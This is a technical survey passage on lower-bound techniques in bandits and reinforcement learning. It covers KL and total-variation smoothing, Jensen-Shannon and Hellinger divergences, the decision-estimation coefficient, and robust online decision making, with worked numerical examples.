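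*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and Mo, 2026) spells out this step. The learner repeatedly picks a point x in an interval and observes only the loss at x. The hard environments have normal noise, and the bound extends to every class of environments that contains them, such as the class of all environments whose noise has tails no heavier than normal.

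The form of the noise still matters. In one environment the loss is x²/2 plus noise, and in the other it is (x − 0.1)²/2 plus noise, with x between 0 and 1. With additive noise of standard deviation 1, no round contributes more than 0.005 to the KL divergence. If the noise were multiplied by x, a round would contribute 0.00125 at x = 0.1, about 12 at x = 0.001, and infinity at x = 0, where the noise disappears and the losses are two different fixed numbers. Zhang and colleagues choose additive noise to avoid this.

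A lower bound for random environments can also apply to a class of deterministic ones, if averaging over the class gives the random environments. Suppose an adversary fixes every arm's reward in every round in advance, as 0 or 1. Each environment is then deterministic, and the KL divergence between two of them is infinite as soon as the learner plays an arm whose reward differs between them in that round. If the adversary draws the whole list of rewards by flipping coins, the learner faces an ordinary random bandit. Its regret averaged over the lists is at least the lower bound for that bandit, so its regret on at least one list must be at least that large. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves its minimax lower bound this way.

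The step is also valid when the learner's observations are noisy, for example because a sensor is imprecise. The smoothed problem is then the actual problem, so σ must be the sensor's noise level, not a number chosen to improve the bound. Rounding does not count as such noise, because a display with two decimals turns 0.504 and 0.506 into 0.50 and 0.51, which are still two different point masses.

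### A budget in total variation

If the smoothed environments are neither in the class nor physically real, a proof can still use them provided that they barely change the history. Let P and Q be the distributions of the history in the exact environments, and P′ and Q′ those in the smoothed ones, all under the same policy. Replacing P by P′ changes the probability of any event by at most TV(P, P′), and similarly for Q. Hence

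**1 − TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − TV(P′, Q′) − TV(P, P′) − TV(Q, Q′).**

The last two terms are the error from smoothing. If smoothing changes each round's reward distribution by at most τ in total variation, the error for each environment is at most 1 − (1 − τ)ᵀ. This holds because we can couple the exact and smoothed environments so that they give the same reward in each round with probability at least 1 − τ, and therefore in all T rounds with probability at least (1 − τ)ᵀ.

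A proof can use up this budget quickly. In the previous section's bandit with rare exact payments, removing the point mass of weight η from arm 2's otherwise normal rewards changes their distribution by η in total variation.

Suppose T = 10,000 and arm 2's two possible means differ by Δ = 0.01, so the gap is 0.005. The KL divergence between the purely normal versions of the history is at most 0.5, so by Pinsker's inequality 1 − TV(P′, Q′) is at least 0.5. The regret bound is 25 times what remains of this 0.5 after subtracting the smoothing error.

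| Weight η | Price per environment | Regret bound after subtracting | Regret bound after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.095 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.632 | none | 4.6 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.99995 | none | 0.0006 |

The last column uses a more careful argument that works when the exact distribution contains the smooth one as a part. In every round, the exact reward distribution is at least 1 − η times the normal one. Every history without an exact payment therefore has at least (1 − η)ᵀ times its probability density in the normal environment. Adding up the smaller of the two densities gives

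1 − TV(P, Q) ≥ (1 − η)ᵀ (1 − TV(P′, Q′)).

At a weight of η = 10⁻⁶, the point masses hardly matter, because the learner will probably never see one. At η = 10⁻³, it sees about ten, and both bounds become too small to be useful. A proof can then use only the first rounds, because regret never falls as more rounds pass. With η = 10⁻³ and Δ = 1/√500, the multiplying version gives a bound of 1.7 for the first 500 rounds, and this bound also holds at T = 10,000.

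No budget can rescue two pure point masses at different values. A point mass at a and a normal distribution around a have a total variation of 1, however small σ is. Other replacements fail too. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so for any P′ and Q′

TV(P, P′) + TV(P′, Q′) + TV(Q′, Q) ≥ TV(P, Q) = 1,

and nothing remains after subtracting the price. Mixing looks more promising at first because it changes each distribution only slightly. With two outcomes and η = 0.01, each replacement costs just 0.005 in a single round. But the mixed distributions still have a total variation of 0.99, and 0.99 + 0.005 + 0.005 is exactly 1. Smoothing can make a real difficulty easier to calculate, but it cannot create one.

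### Changing the comparison instead of the data

Another way to keep KL finite is to leave P and Q as they are and measure their distance from a mixture of the two. Let M = wP + (1 − w)Q. Every event has at least w times as much probability under M as under P, so the likelihood ratio P/M never exceeds 1/w. Therefore

**KL(P‖M) ≤ log(1/w).**

This holds for any P and Q. Two different point masses attain the limit exactly.

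Taking w = ½ and averaging the two directions gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

**JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).**

The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS(P, Q) is symmetric and lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.693. It also bounds total variation. Since M is halfway between P and Q, its total variation from each is ½ TV(P, Q). By Pinsker's inequality, each KL term is then at least ½ TV(P, Q)². JS(P, Q) is the average of the two terms, so TV(P, Q) ≤ √(2 JS(P, Q)).

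If a reward is always 0 under Q and is 1 with probability 0.01 under P, then for 100 samples KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.296. The total variation is therefore at most 0.77, and every test has an error sum of at least 0.23. The smallest achievable sum is 0.366. For two different point masses, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and the bound on total variation is 1.18. This is no restriction, since total variation never exceeds 1, and that is correct because one observation identifies the distribution.

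The cap log(1/w) therefore does not show that a problem is hard. With M equally likely environments, the cap on the KL divergence from each one to their average is log M, and Fano's inequality gives only a trivial bound when the divergence is that large. A useful lower bound needs a divergence well below the cap.

Mixing the two distributions over whole histories with equal weights keeps the KL divergence at or below log 2 for any horizon. If the proof instead mixes the two reward distributions separately in each round, the bound is log 2 per round, or about 6,931 over 10,000 rounds.

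### Why a Bayesian predictor's loss is finite

The same inequality explains a classical result on prediction. A Bayesian predictor starts with prior weights on a list of candidate sources and predicts each symbol using the weighted mixture ξ of all the candidates, updating the weights as it goes. Let μ be the true source, with prior weight w. By the chain rule, the expected KL divergences from the true next-symbol probabilities to the predicted ones add up to the KL divergence of the whole sequence. The mixture gives every sequence at least w times its true probability, so

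**total expected KL loss ≤ log(1/w), over any number of rounds.**

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, credit a version of this theorem to Ray Solomonoff. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the total is at most 6.9, even if the sequence is infinite and some or all of the candidates are deterministic.

For example, suppose the predictor gives equal weight to a fair coin and a source that always produces 1. If the true source always produces 1, the predictor's first forecast gives that symbol probability 0.75, for a loss of 0.288. The second gives it probability 0.833, for a loss of 0.182. The total loss approaches log 2 and never exceeds it.

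If the fair coin is the true source, the expected total is still at most log 2, but an unlucky run can make the total much larger. After ten 1s in a row, the predictor gives 0 a probability of only about 0.0005 on the next flip, and the KL loss for that round is 3.1. Lattimore and colleagues use this pair to prove that the total KL loss exceeds a quantity of order log²(1/δ) with probability at least δ. For δ = 1/1,024 and equal weights, that quantity is 12.1. The total squared Hellinger loss has a lighter tail, and the level it exceeds with probability δ grows only like log(1/δ).

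A predictor that gives the true source no prior weight can incur an infinite loss. For example, if it considers only the source that always produces 1, its loss becomes infinite at the first 0 from a fair coin. A uniform prior over all coin biases also gives the exact value ½ zero probability, but it gives every interval around ½ positive probability. With this prior, the total KL loss on a fair coin is finite after any number of flips. It is about 1.6 after 100 flips and 3.9 after 10,000, and it grows without limit, roughly as ½ log n after n flips.

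In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) bound this loss using the prior weight of the candidates near the truth. If the candidates within a KL divergence of ε² per round have total weight W, the loss over n rounds is at most nε² + log(1/W). For the fair coin, biases within r of ½ have weight 2r and a divergence of at most about 2r². The bound is then roughly 2nr² + log(1/(2r)), which is smallest at r = 1/(2√n) and equals ½ + ½ log n. At n = 10,000 the bound is 5.1, and the actual loss is 3.9. The paper uses this result to explain how very large models can learn from limited data, since many parameter settings may lie close to a simple source and together have a large weight.

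### Noise in a demonstrator's actions

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applies smoothing to the histories of a robot that learns by copying a supervisor. A robot trained on perfect demonstrations can drift into situations the supervisor never showed it. DART adds random disturbances to the supervisor's actions, so the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes.

The analysis compares the robot's histories with the supervisor's. If the supervisor is deterministic and the robot sometimes acts differently, some of the robot's histories have probability zero under the supervisor, so the KL divergence is infinite. Laskey and colleagues argue that adding Gaussian noise to the supervisor's actions makes the divergence finite. With continuous controls, this requires the robot's actions to be random too, because a deterministic robot puts all its probability on a single control, which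 has probability zero under a Gaussian.

The repair works when the number of controls is finite. Suppose there are five controls and 100 steps, and the noisy supervisor makes its intended choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Each step where a deterministic robot agrees with the intended choice adds log(1/(1 − ε)) to the divergence, and each disagreement adds log(4/ε). The divergence is smallest when ε equals the robot's rate of disagreement. If the robot disagrees 5 times per run on average, the minimum is 26.8.

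DART's guarantee limits how much the robot's total loss can differ between its own histories and the demonstrations. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the limit over T steps is T√(KL/2). With T = 100 and a divergence of 26.8, the limit is 366, although the difference can never exceed 100. For a robot that disagrees only 0.2 times per run, the divergence is 1.72 and the limit is 93.

Total variation gives a tighter bound and needs no noise. The robot and the noiseless supervisor produce the same histories until they first disagree, so the total variation is at most the probability that they ever disagree. That probability is at most 0.2, which limits the difference to 20.

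The practical benefit of the noise came from the demonstrations. In a test where four people taught a robot to reach a bottle behind other objects, DART succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary copying. Doubling a setting that controls the amount of noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%.

### Noise in an agent's observations

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) uses smoothing to guarantee a minimum level of performance for a trained agent when an adversary tampers with its observations. The lower bound in the title is this minimum, not a bound on regret.

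The agent adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before it acts. If the true state is s and the adversary shifts the observation by δ, the agent acts on a normal value centred on s + δ instead of s. For a shift of size at most ε, the total variation between the two is at most

**2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.**

The certificate is the worst performance over all distributions of histories within that distance of the untampered one. Li and colleagues measure performance with a utility that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but average reward illustrates the idea. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.8 without tampering. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the total variation is at most 0.197, so the average stays above 0.60 under attack. With σ = 0.05, the guarantee falls to 0.12. More noise lowers the bound on total variation but can also lower the untampered average,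 because it makes the agent's observations less accurate.

The smoothing is legitimate here because the agent adds the noise when it is deployed. The certificate covers only this noisy policy. If the same agent acts on exact observations, s and s + δ give two point masses at total variation distance 1, so the method gives no guarantee.

The derivation also assumes that the adversary tampers only with the first observation. The divergence decomposition can remove this assumption, with a slightly weaker guarantee. If the sizes of all the shifts add up to at most ε, their squares add up to at most ε², so the KL divergence of the whole history is at most ε²/(2σ²). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is then at most ε/(2σ), which is 0.25 in the example instead of 0.197, and the guarantee is 0.55. If the adversary can shift every observation by the full ε, the KL divergence can reach 25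 over 200 steps, and Pinsker's inequality no longer gives any guarantee.

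## Bounds that stay finite: Hellinger distance and the decision-estimation coefficient, 2021 to 2026

A proof can also leave the environments unsmoothed and use a divergence that is never infinite. Much of the general theory since 2021 uses the squared Hellinger distance H², which measures how little two distributions overlap. It never exceeds 1, even when each distribution has a point mass that the other lacks, and a small H² guarantees a small total variation. Unlike total variation, it grows with the square of the gap, as KL does, so its sum over many rounds can stay small.

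### The chain rule becomes an inequality

The divergence decomposition gives the KL divergence of a history exactly, as a sum of expected contributions from each round. The squared Hellinger distance H² has no such identity when the learner chooses its own data.

For example, suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.01 in environment P and 0.06 in environment Q. The learner plays arm 1 once. If it gives a reward, the learner next plays arm 2, whose reward is always 0 in P and always 1 in Q. Otherwise, the learner plays arm 3, which has the same reward distribution in both environments.

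- Once arm 1 has paid, no complete history is possible in both environments. The overlap therefore comes only from the other histories and is √(0.99 × 0.94) = 0.965, so H² for the whole history is 0.0353.
- The first round has an H² of 0.0108. The second has an H² of 1 if the learner plays arm 2, which happens with probability 0.01 in P. The expected sum in P is 0.0208.

The history's H² is 70% larger than the expected sum. The overlap weights each path by √(PQ), so it gives the path to arm 2 more weight than P does. As with chi-squared, an exact formula involves a third environment R, in which the reward probabilities of arm a are proportional to √(P_a(x)Q_a(x)):

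**1 − H²(P, Q) = E_R[Π_a (1 − H²_a)^(N_a(T))].**

A history that plays an arm with H²_a = 1 contributes nothing. A product of factors 1 − H²_a is at least one minus the sum of the H²_a, so the history's H² is at most Σ_a E_R[N_a(T)] H²_a. But a lower-bound proof usually controls the number of plays under P, not under R.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proved an inequality that uses P:

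**H²(P, Q) ≤ 100 log(T) × E_P[sum over rounds of that round's H²].**

If no likelihood ratio in a single round exceeds V, where V is at least e, then 3 log V can replace the factor 100 log T. At T = 10,000, 100 log T is about 921. For coins with payout probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.5, so we can take V = e, and the factor is 3.

Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, removed the logarithm. They replaced the factor with 7, using a theorem that T. S. Jayram had published in 2009 for a problem about communication between several parties. With only two rounds, a short argument gives a factor of 2:

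1. Write PQ for the process whose first round follows P and whose second round follows Q, and define PP, QP and QQ similarly.
2. The overlap of PP and QQ has a factor √(PQ) from each round. The overlap of PQ and QP has exactly the same factors, so H²(PP, QQ) = H²(PQ, QP).
3. The unsquared distance H obeys the triangle inequality, so H(PQ, QP) ≤ H(PQ, PP) + H(PP, QP). Squaring gives H²(PQ, QP) ≤ 2H²(PQ, PP) + 2H²(PP, QP).
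4. PQ and PP differ only in the second round, so their H² is the expected second-round H² under P. PP and QP differ only in the first round.

In the example this gives 2 × 0.0208 = 0.0417, above the true value of 0.0353. Repeating the argument over more rounds would double the factor each time, but Jayram's theorem keeps the accumulated loss below 7/2 for any number of rounds. Handling the rounds in groups of at most two adds another factor of 2.

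The factor of 7 weakens the results, but they remain useful. In the example, the inequality gives H² ≤ 0.146, so the sum of any test's error probabilities is at least 0.48. The smallest possible sum is 0.94. KL(P‖Q) is infinite, so the lower bound based on it is zero. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) uses the same inequality to test whether data are uniform. *Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems* (2026) uses Jayram's rule for sequences whose terms depend on one another.

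As a partial converse, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that the expected H² of a second observation given the first is at most four times the H² of the pair. The sum over many rounds has no such limit. For 1,000 independent flips of the 0.6 or 0.4 coin, the sum is 20.2, while the H² of the whole sequence is below 1. Lower-bound proofs therefore choose environments for which the sum stays small.

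### The decision-estimation coefficient

The chain inequality lets us study a T-round problem through a one-round game. Foster, Kakade and colleagues called the value of this game the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) introduced the constrained version, which gives sharper bounds.

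A decision π can be an arm or a policy for a whole episode, and M(π) is the distribution of everything the learner observes after that decision in environment M. Fix a reference environment M̄, a class of possible environments and a radius ε. Then

**dec_ε(M̄) = min over p, max over M, of E_p[gap of π in M], subject to E_p[H²(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ ε².**

The learner first chooses a probability distribution p over decisions. An opponent then chooses the environment M in which p loses the most reward, but M must look almost the same as M̄ under the decisions the learner makes. If no environment in the class meets the constraint, the value is zero. A large coefficient means that the learner cannot avoid large losses and gather information at the same time. (Foster, Golowich and Han define H² without the factor ½, which changes the constants.)

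For example, suppose M̄ is a two-armed bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The class consists of the environments that raise one arm's probability of reward 1 to ½ + Δ, for Δ from 0 to ½.

1. For small Δ, H² between the two coins is about Δ²/2.
2. Suppose the learner plays each arm with probability ½. The opponent's constraint is ½ × Δ²/2 ≤ ε², so Δ can be at most 2ε.
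3. The learner picks the worse arm half the time and loses ½ × 2ε = ε.
4. If the learner favours one arm, the opponent raises the other, which the learner now plays less often. The opponent can then use a larger Δ, and the learner also makes the mistake more often.

The coefficient is therefore about ε. With A arms the same calculation gives (1 − 1/A)√(2A) ε. Evaluating the coefficient at a radius of order 1/√T and multiplying by T gives regret of order √(AT), the familiar worst-case rate. Foster, Golowich and Han list the coefficients of other standard problems, apart from constants and logarithms:

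| Problem | Coefficient | Regret lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | ε√A | √(AT) |
| Linear rewards in d dimensions | ε√d | √(dT) |
| Episodes of H steps, S states, A actions | ε√(HSA) | √(HSAT) |
| Rewards that vary smoothly (Lipschitz) over d dimensions | ε^(2/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |
| A arms with exact rewards of 0 or 1 | jumps from 0 to about 1 at ε = 1/√A | the smaller of A and T |

The last row covers the case where KL was infinite. Suppose at most one of 100 arms always pays 1 and the others always pay 0, and let M̄ be the environment where none pays. If arm j pays in the alternative, H² is 1 on that arm and 0 elsewhere, so the constraint is p_j ≤ ε², where p_j is the probability of playing arm j. If ε is below 0.1, the learner can exclude every alternative by playing all arms equally often, so the coefficient is 0. At ε = 0.1, some arm always has probability at most 0.01, and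 the coefficient is 0.99. The radius shrinks like 1/√T, so this jump corresponds to a search of on the order of 100 rounds.

The original DEC replaces the constraint with a penalty. The opponent may choose any environment, but the penalty subtracts γ times the average H² between that environment and M̄ from the opponent's objective. In the two-armed example, the opponent maximises Δ/2 − γΔ²/4, which gives 1/(4γ). Adding back γε² and minimising over γ gives ε, the same as the constrained version. However, the penalty version can be larger when the constrained coefficient has a jump.

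### From the coefficient to a lower bound

The lower bound is easiest to explain for a learner that explores for T rounds and then recommends one decision. In this version of the coefficient, the learner chooses a distribution q for exploring and a distribution p for the recommendation, and the constraint applies to q.

1. Run the learner in M̄. Let q be the average distribution of its plays and p the distribution of its recommendation.
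2. By the definition of the coefficient, some environment M in the class is within ε² of M̄ under q, yet p has an expected gap in M of at least dec_ε.
3. By the chain inequality, H² between the two histories is at most 7Tε². With ε = 1/(20√T) this is 0.0175, so the total variation is at most 0.187.
4. The learner therefore makes nearly the same recommendations in M as in M̄, including the bad ones.

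The choice of M depends on the learner, as in the least-played-arm proof. Step 4 has a weakness because the expected gap in step 2 could come from very bad decisions with a total probability below 0.187, and the learner might avoid all of these in M.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by using a quantile version of the coefficient, in which the opponent must cause a loss of at least some size with at least a given probability. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, they show that the two versions are close, and this gives

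**expected gap of the recommendation ≥ ¼ (dec_ε − 8ε), with ε = 1/(28√T).**

(They state the result for 1/(20√T), and for that value their argument gives a factor of about 0.2 instead of ¼.) A learner can recommend one of its T plays at random, so its worst-case regret is at least T times the right-hand side.

With 1,000 arms and T = 10,000, the bound on regret is about 33. The direct proof for coin-flip rewards, which averages over the arms, gives 558. With this reference environment, the new bound is positive only if there are at least 34 arms, and the original condition in Foster, Golowich and Han would require about 4,600. The DEC is therefore more useful for finding the rate in a complicated class than good constants in a simple one.

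The logarithm in the chain inequality also affects the radius. Foster, Golowich and Han had only the 2021 inequality, so their radius was of order 1/√(T log T) unless the likelihood ratios were bounded. With the factor 7, Chen and colleagues obtain 1/√T without assuming bounded ratios.

### References outside the class

The reference environment M̄ need not be one that the learner could face. Suppose exactly one of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. If M̄ is the environment where arm 1 gives the reward of 1, the learner can put all its probability on arm 1. That arm gives 0 in every alternative, so H² is 1 and the constraint excludes the alternative. The same is true for every other reference in the class, so if references had to come from the class, the coefficient would be 0 for every ε below 1, even though finding the rewarding arm takes about 50 rounds on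 average.

Now let M̄ be the average of the 100 environments, so that every arm pays 1 with probability 0.01. For any p, some arm j has probability at most 0.01. In the environment where arm j pays, the learner's expected gap is at least 0.99, and the average H² from M̄ is at most 0.014. The coefficient is therefore at least 0.99 at ε = 0.119.

A learner that does well in every environment of the class may do badly in such an average, so a proof cannot start from its performance there. Foster, Golowich and Han instead choose two environments in the class, M₁ and M₂, that are both close to M̄. They choose M₁ first, then choose M₂ so that decisions that are nearly optimal in M₁ tend to be bad in M₂. The proof uses M̄ only to show that the learner behaves similarly in both.

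### Why the upper bounds are larger

A learner can also use the coefficient to choose its actions. In each round, the estimation-to-decisions algorithm estimates the environment from past data, uses the estimate as M̄, and plays the distribution p that minimises the coefficient. If the true environment is within ε² of the estimate under p, the expected loss in that round is at most the coefficient.

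An estimator usually guarantees only a small total error over T rounds, so in some rounds the true environment can be too far from the estimate to meet the constraint. When only the final recommendation matters, Foster, Golowich and Han solve this by setting ε² to a few times the average error. The true environment then meets the constraint in at least half of the rounds. The algorithm picks a few rounds at random, tests the estimates from those rounds on fresh data, and uses the best one.

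The upper and lower bounds differ mainly in their radius. The upper bound uses a radius of order √(E/T), where E is the total error, while the lower bound uses 1/√T. For a finite class of environments, E is at most about the logarithm of the size of the class.

For linear rewards in d dimensions, the upper bound matches the true regret, which is of order d√T, but the coefficient gives a lower bound of only order √(dT). With d = 100 and a million rounds, these are 100,000 and 10,000, apart from constants and logarithms. One factor of √d in the true regret reflects the difficulty of exploring, and the other reflects the difficulty of estimating d unknown numbers. A proof that compares the learner's behaviour in one or two environments with a reference accounts for only the first.

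The estimator must also work online, predicting each round before seeing its result. Foster, Han and colleagues study learners that use an ordinary offline estimator, whose error on past rounds is at most β. Their algorithm keeps every candidate that is consistent with the past estimates and predicts with a random one. A candidate can accumulate an error of only about β + 1 before the algorithm discards it, so the total error is of order (β + 1) log N for N candidates. They also construct a prediction problem where no algorithm that relies on the offline estimator can improve on this order.

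### One inequality for Fano, Le Cam and Assouad

Fano's and Assouad's methods capture the difficulty of estimation but were hard to apply to learners that choose their own data. Chen and colleagues derive both methods and the DEC bound from one inequality. The total-variation version of this inequality gave the exact probability of finding the one arm among 100 that gives a reward.

Choose an f-divergence, a prior distribution over environments, a loss level Δ and any reference distribution Q over histories. Let ρ be the probability that the loss is below Δ when the environment comes from the prior but the history comes from Q and is independent of the environment. Chen and colleagues call such a history "ghost data". Suppose that ρ ≤ 1 − δ and

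**average over the prior of D_f(P_M‖Q) < D_f(coin with probability 1 − δ ‖ coin with probability ρ).**

Then the true probability of a loss of at least Δ, averaged over the prior, is at least δ. The proof has three steps:

1. Let s be the probability that the loss is below Δ when the data really come from the chosen environment.
2. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between coins with probabilities s and ρ is at most the average on the left.
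3. If s were above 1 − δ, it would be at least as far from ρ as 1 − δ is, so the coin divergence would be at least the right-hand side. This contradicts the assumption.

Each method corresponds to a different choice:

| Method | Divergence | Prior | Reference Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fano | KL | many environments, often equally likely | average of their histories |
| Le Cam | total variation | two environments, or two mixtures | average of the two |
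| Assouad | total variation | the two values of one unknown sign at a time | average of the two |
| DEC | squared Hellinger | a single environment chosen against the learner | history in M̄ |

In Le Cam's case, each of the two distributions has total variation distance ½TV(P, Q) from their average, and ρ is at most ½. The inequality therefore gives a failure probability of at least ½(1 − TV(P, Q)), the same bound as the testing identity.

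The classical methods require that, for any two environments, every decision is bad in at least one of them. Many interactive problems violate this condition because some decisions are reasonably good in both. The new inequality requires only that the learner's decisions on ghost data are usually bad for the environment drawn from the prior.

Squared Hellinger distance also gives a useful lower bound on the probability of events too rare for total variation. If an event has probability b in the reference, its probability in M is at least (√b − √(2H²))² whenever √b > √(2H²). With H² = 0.0175, an event of probability 0.05 in the reference has probability at least 0.0013 in M, while the total variation bound of 0.187 does not rule out zero.

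Chen and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the learner's loss. At a radius of (1/14)√(δ/T), there is an environment in which the loss is at least the quantile coefficient with probability at least δ/2. The loss can be defined without rewards, for example as the error in an estimate of the environment.

The inequality also recovers the missing √d in linear bandits. The proof uses KL to bound the total information any learner can collect about the unknown parameters over T rounds.

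### When a noisy bandit is learnable

Chen and colleagues use the fractional covering number N(Δ) to measure how hard it is to find a good decision. It equals 1/γ, where γ, the maximin volume, is the highest probability a learner can guarantee, before seeing any data, of drawing a decision with gap at most Δ. Hanneke and Yang introduced γ for bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.

If every round contributes at most C to the KL divergence from some reference environment, a learner that finds a decision with gap below Δ with probability above ½ needs at least

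**T ≥ (log N(2Δ) − 2)/(2C).**

When mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is normal with variance 1, C is at most ½. An average regret of about Δ can be reached in at most order N(Δ/2)/Δ² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bandit class with this noise is therefore learnable exactly when N(Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0.

This does not contradict Hanneke and Yang's undecidable case, which relies on exact rewards and so has no finite C.

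The characterisation determines whether learning is possible but gives little information about how long it takes. With 1,000 unrelated arms and a small Δ, N is 1,000 and the lower bound is 4.9 rounds, while the true number is at least of order 1,000. For linear rewards, log N is of order d and the lower bound is much closer to the true number, so no formula based on N alone can be accurate in both cases.

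Combining the covering number with the DEC narrows the gap. The DEC suggests a number of rounds D, the smallest 1/ε² for which the coefficient is at most Δ. Suppose the class is convex, so that it contains the average of any two of its environments, and satisfies some regularity conditions. Then the required number of rounds is at least the larger of D and log N and at most their product, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and small changes to Δ. For D = 1,000 and log N = 50, these bounds are 1,000 and 50,000.

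For classes that are not convex, the upper bound uses the coefficient of the enlarged class that includes all averages of its members. Chen and colleagues cite a class of partially observable decision processes for which this enlargement is necessary.

### When the learner estimates more than it needs

A criticism of Hellinger-based algorithms is that they estimate the distribution of every observation, even if much of it is unrelated to reward. Suppose a two-armed bandit also displays 100 lights in each round. Each light is on with probability 0.4 or 0.6, independently of the arms, and the learner does not know which probability applies. If there are two possibilities for the better arm, the class has 2¹⁰¹ environments and the logarithm of its size is 70. The lights make the estimation bound a hundred times larger, and the radius ten times larger, than for the two arms alone, although they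 make it no harder to choose an arm.

The fractional covering number avoids this because it counts good decisions rather than environments. Choosing an arm by coin toss succeeds with probability ½, so N is at most 2 and log N is at most 0.69, with or without the lights. This also helps in less artificial problems. For concave reward functions in d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of environments needed to approximate the class grows exponentially in d, while log N grows roughly in proportion to d.

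Another solution is to measure only what affects reward. For bandits with a known class of mean-reward functions, Chen and colleagues replaced H² in the coefficient with the squared difference between mean rewards. Foster, Golowich and three co-authors extended the approach in 2023 to model-free reinforcement learning, where the learner estimates value functions (the expected future reward from each state) instead of the full transition probabilities.

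The lower-bound argument still depends on Hellinger distance. A learner may be able to distinguish two environments with the same mean rewards if their observations differ, so closeness in mean reward alone does not bound the total variation between histories. With noise of known variance, Hellinger distance and the difference in mean rewards nearly agree when that difference is small. Otherwise, an upper bound based on value functions and a lower bound based on H² can involve different coefficients, which makes it harder to prove that the bounds closely match.

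### Environments specified only in part

The results so far assume that the true environment belongs to the learner's class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for agents in the physical world. Describing the world exactly as a Markov decision process would require an astronomically large state space, and simulating the world is far beyond the agent's computing power. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities may describe a household robot's own movements fairly well, but not the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier.

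Their models therefore assign a convex set of distributions to each action. In every round, nature may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on the whole history. For example, the only constraints might be that the mean reward is at least 0.7 for arm 1 and at least 0.5 for arm 2. Regret is measured against the best guaranteed mean reward, which is 0.7 here. A learner that averages 0.7 per round has no regret under this model, even if arm 1's mean reward is 0.8.

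Comparing sets requires a one-sided distance. For sets Ψ and Φ,

**H(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of H(μ, ν).**

The distance from Ψ to Φ is small when every member of Ψ has a close match in Φ. Let Ψ contain only a fair coin, and let Φ contain all coins with a payout probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The distance from Ψ to Φ is 0 because Φ also contains the fair coin, so data from a fair coin can never rule Φ out. The squared distance from Φ to Ψ is 0.021, which is the squared distance between the fair coin and the coin farthest from it in Φ, the one with probability 0.7.

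Appel and Kosoy also soften the constraint in the DEC, because they could not control regret in rounds where the true model was too far from the estimate. In their "fuzzy" coefficient, the opponent can choose a model at twice the permitted squared distance, but then only half the loss counts. In the example where at most one of 100 arms gives an exact reward, the constrained coefficient is 0 at ε = 0.05, while the fuzzy coefficient is 0.25, because an alternative has an average squared distance of 0.01, four times the permitted 0.0025.

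Their upper bound uses an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model is a bettor that profits when the market's forecasts are inconsistent with it, and another, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overstate rewards. The pessimistic bettor is needed because a forecast can be consistent with a true model and still be too optimistic. For example, if the model requires a reward of at least 0.7 and the arm's reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but too high.

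The lower bound reduces the problem to ordinary environments:

1. Fix a policy and choose the reference M̄ with the largest fuzzy coefficient. It can assign a single distribution to each action.
2. For each model M, let nature always choose the member of M's set that is nearest to M̄. The model permits this, so the policy's worst regret under M is at least its regret in the resulting environment.
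3. That environment is an ordinary one, and its distance from M̄ is exactly the one-sided distance. The chain inequality therefore applies.
4. If the radius is r, the regret is at least about T × [dec_r − r√(200 T log T)]. The subtracted term bounds the change in the learner's behaviour between the two environments.

The bound is positive only if r is small enough for the coefficient to exceed the subtracted term. When the coefficient scales as r^s, r^(1−s) must be below about 1/√(T log T), so r must be much smaller than the 1/√T radius of the ordinary theory. The exponent of T in the regret lower bound is then 1 − s/(2(1 − s)), compared with 1 − s/2 in the upper bound. The table omits estimation terms and logarithms.

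| Coefficient scales as | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Appel and Kosoy use the 2021 chain inequality with its factor of 100 log T. Replacing that factor with the later factor of 7 would improve the constants but not the exponents. For a coefficient of exactly ε^(1/2) and a million rounds, the lower bound would rise from about 4.8 to 67, still far below T^(3/4), which is about 31,600.

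The bounds still determine when regret can grow no faster than T^c for some c < 1. If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can achieve such a rate. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the estimation errors also grow no faster than some power of T below 1, their algorithm achieves one.

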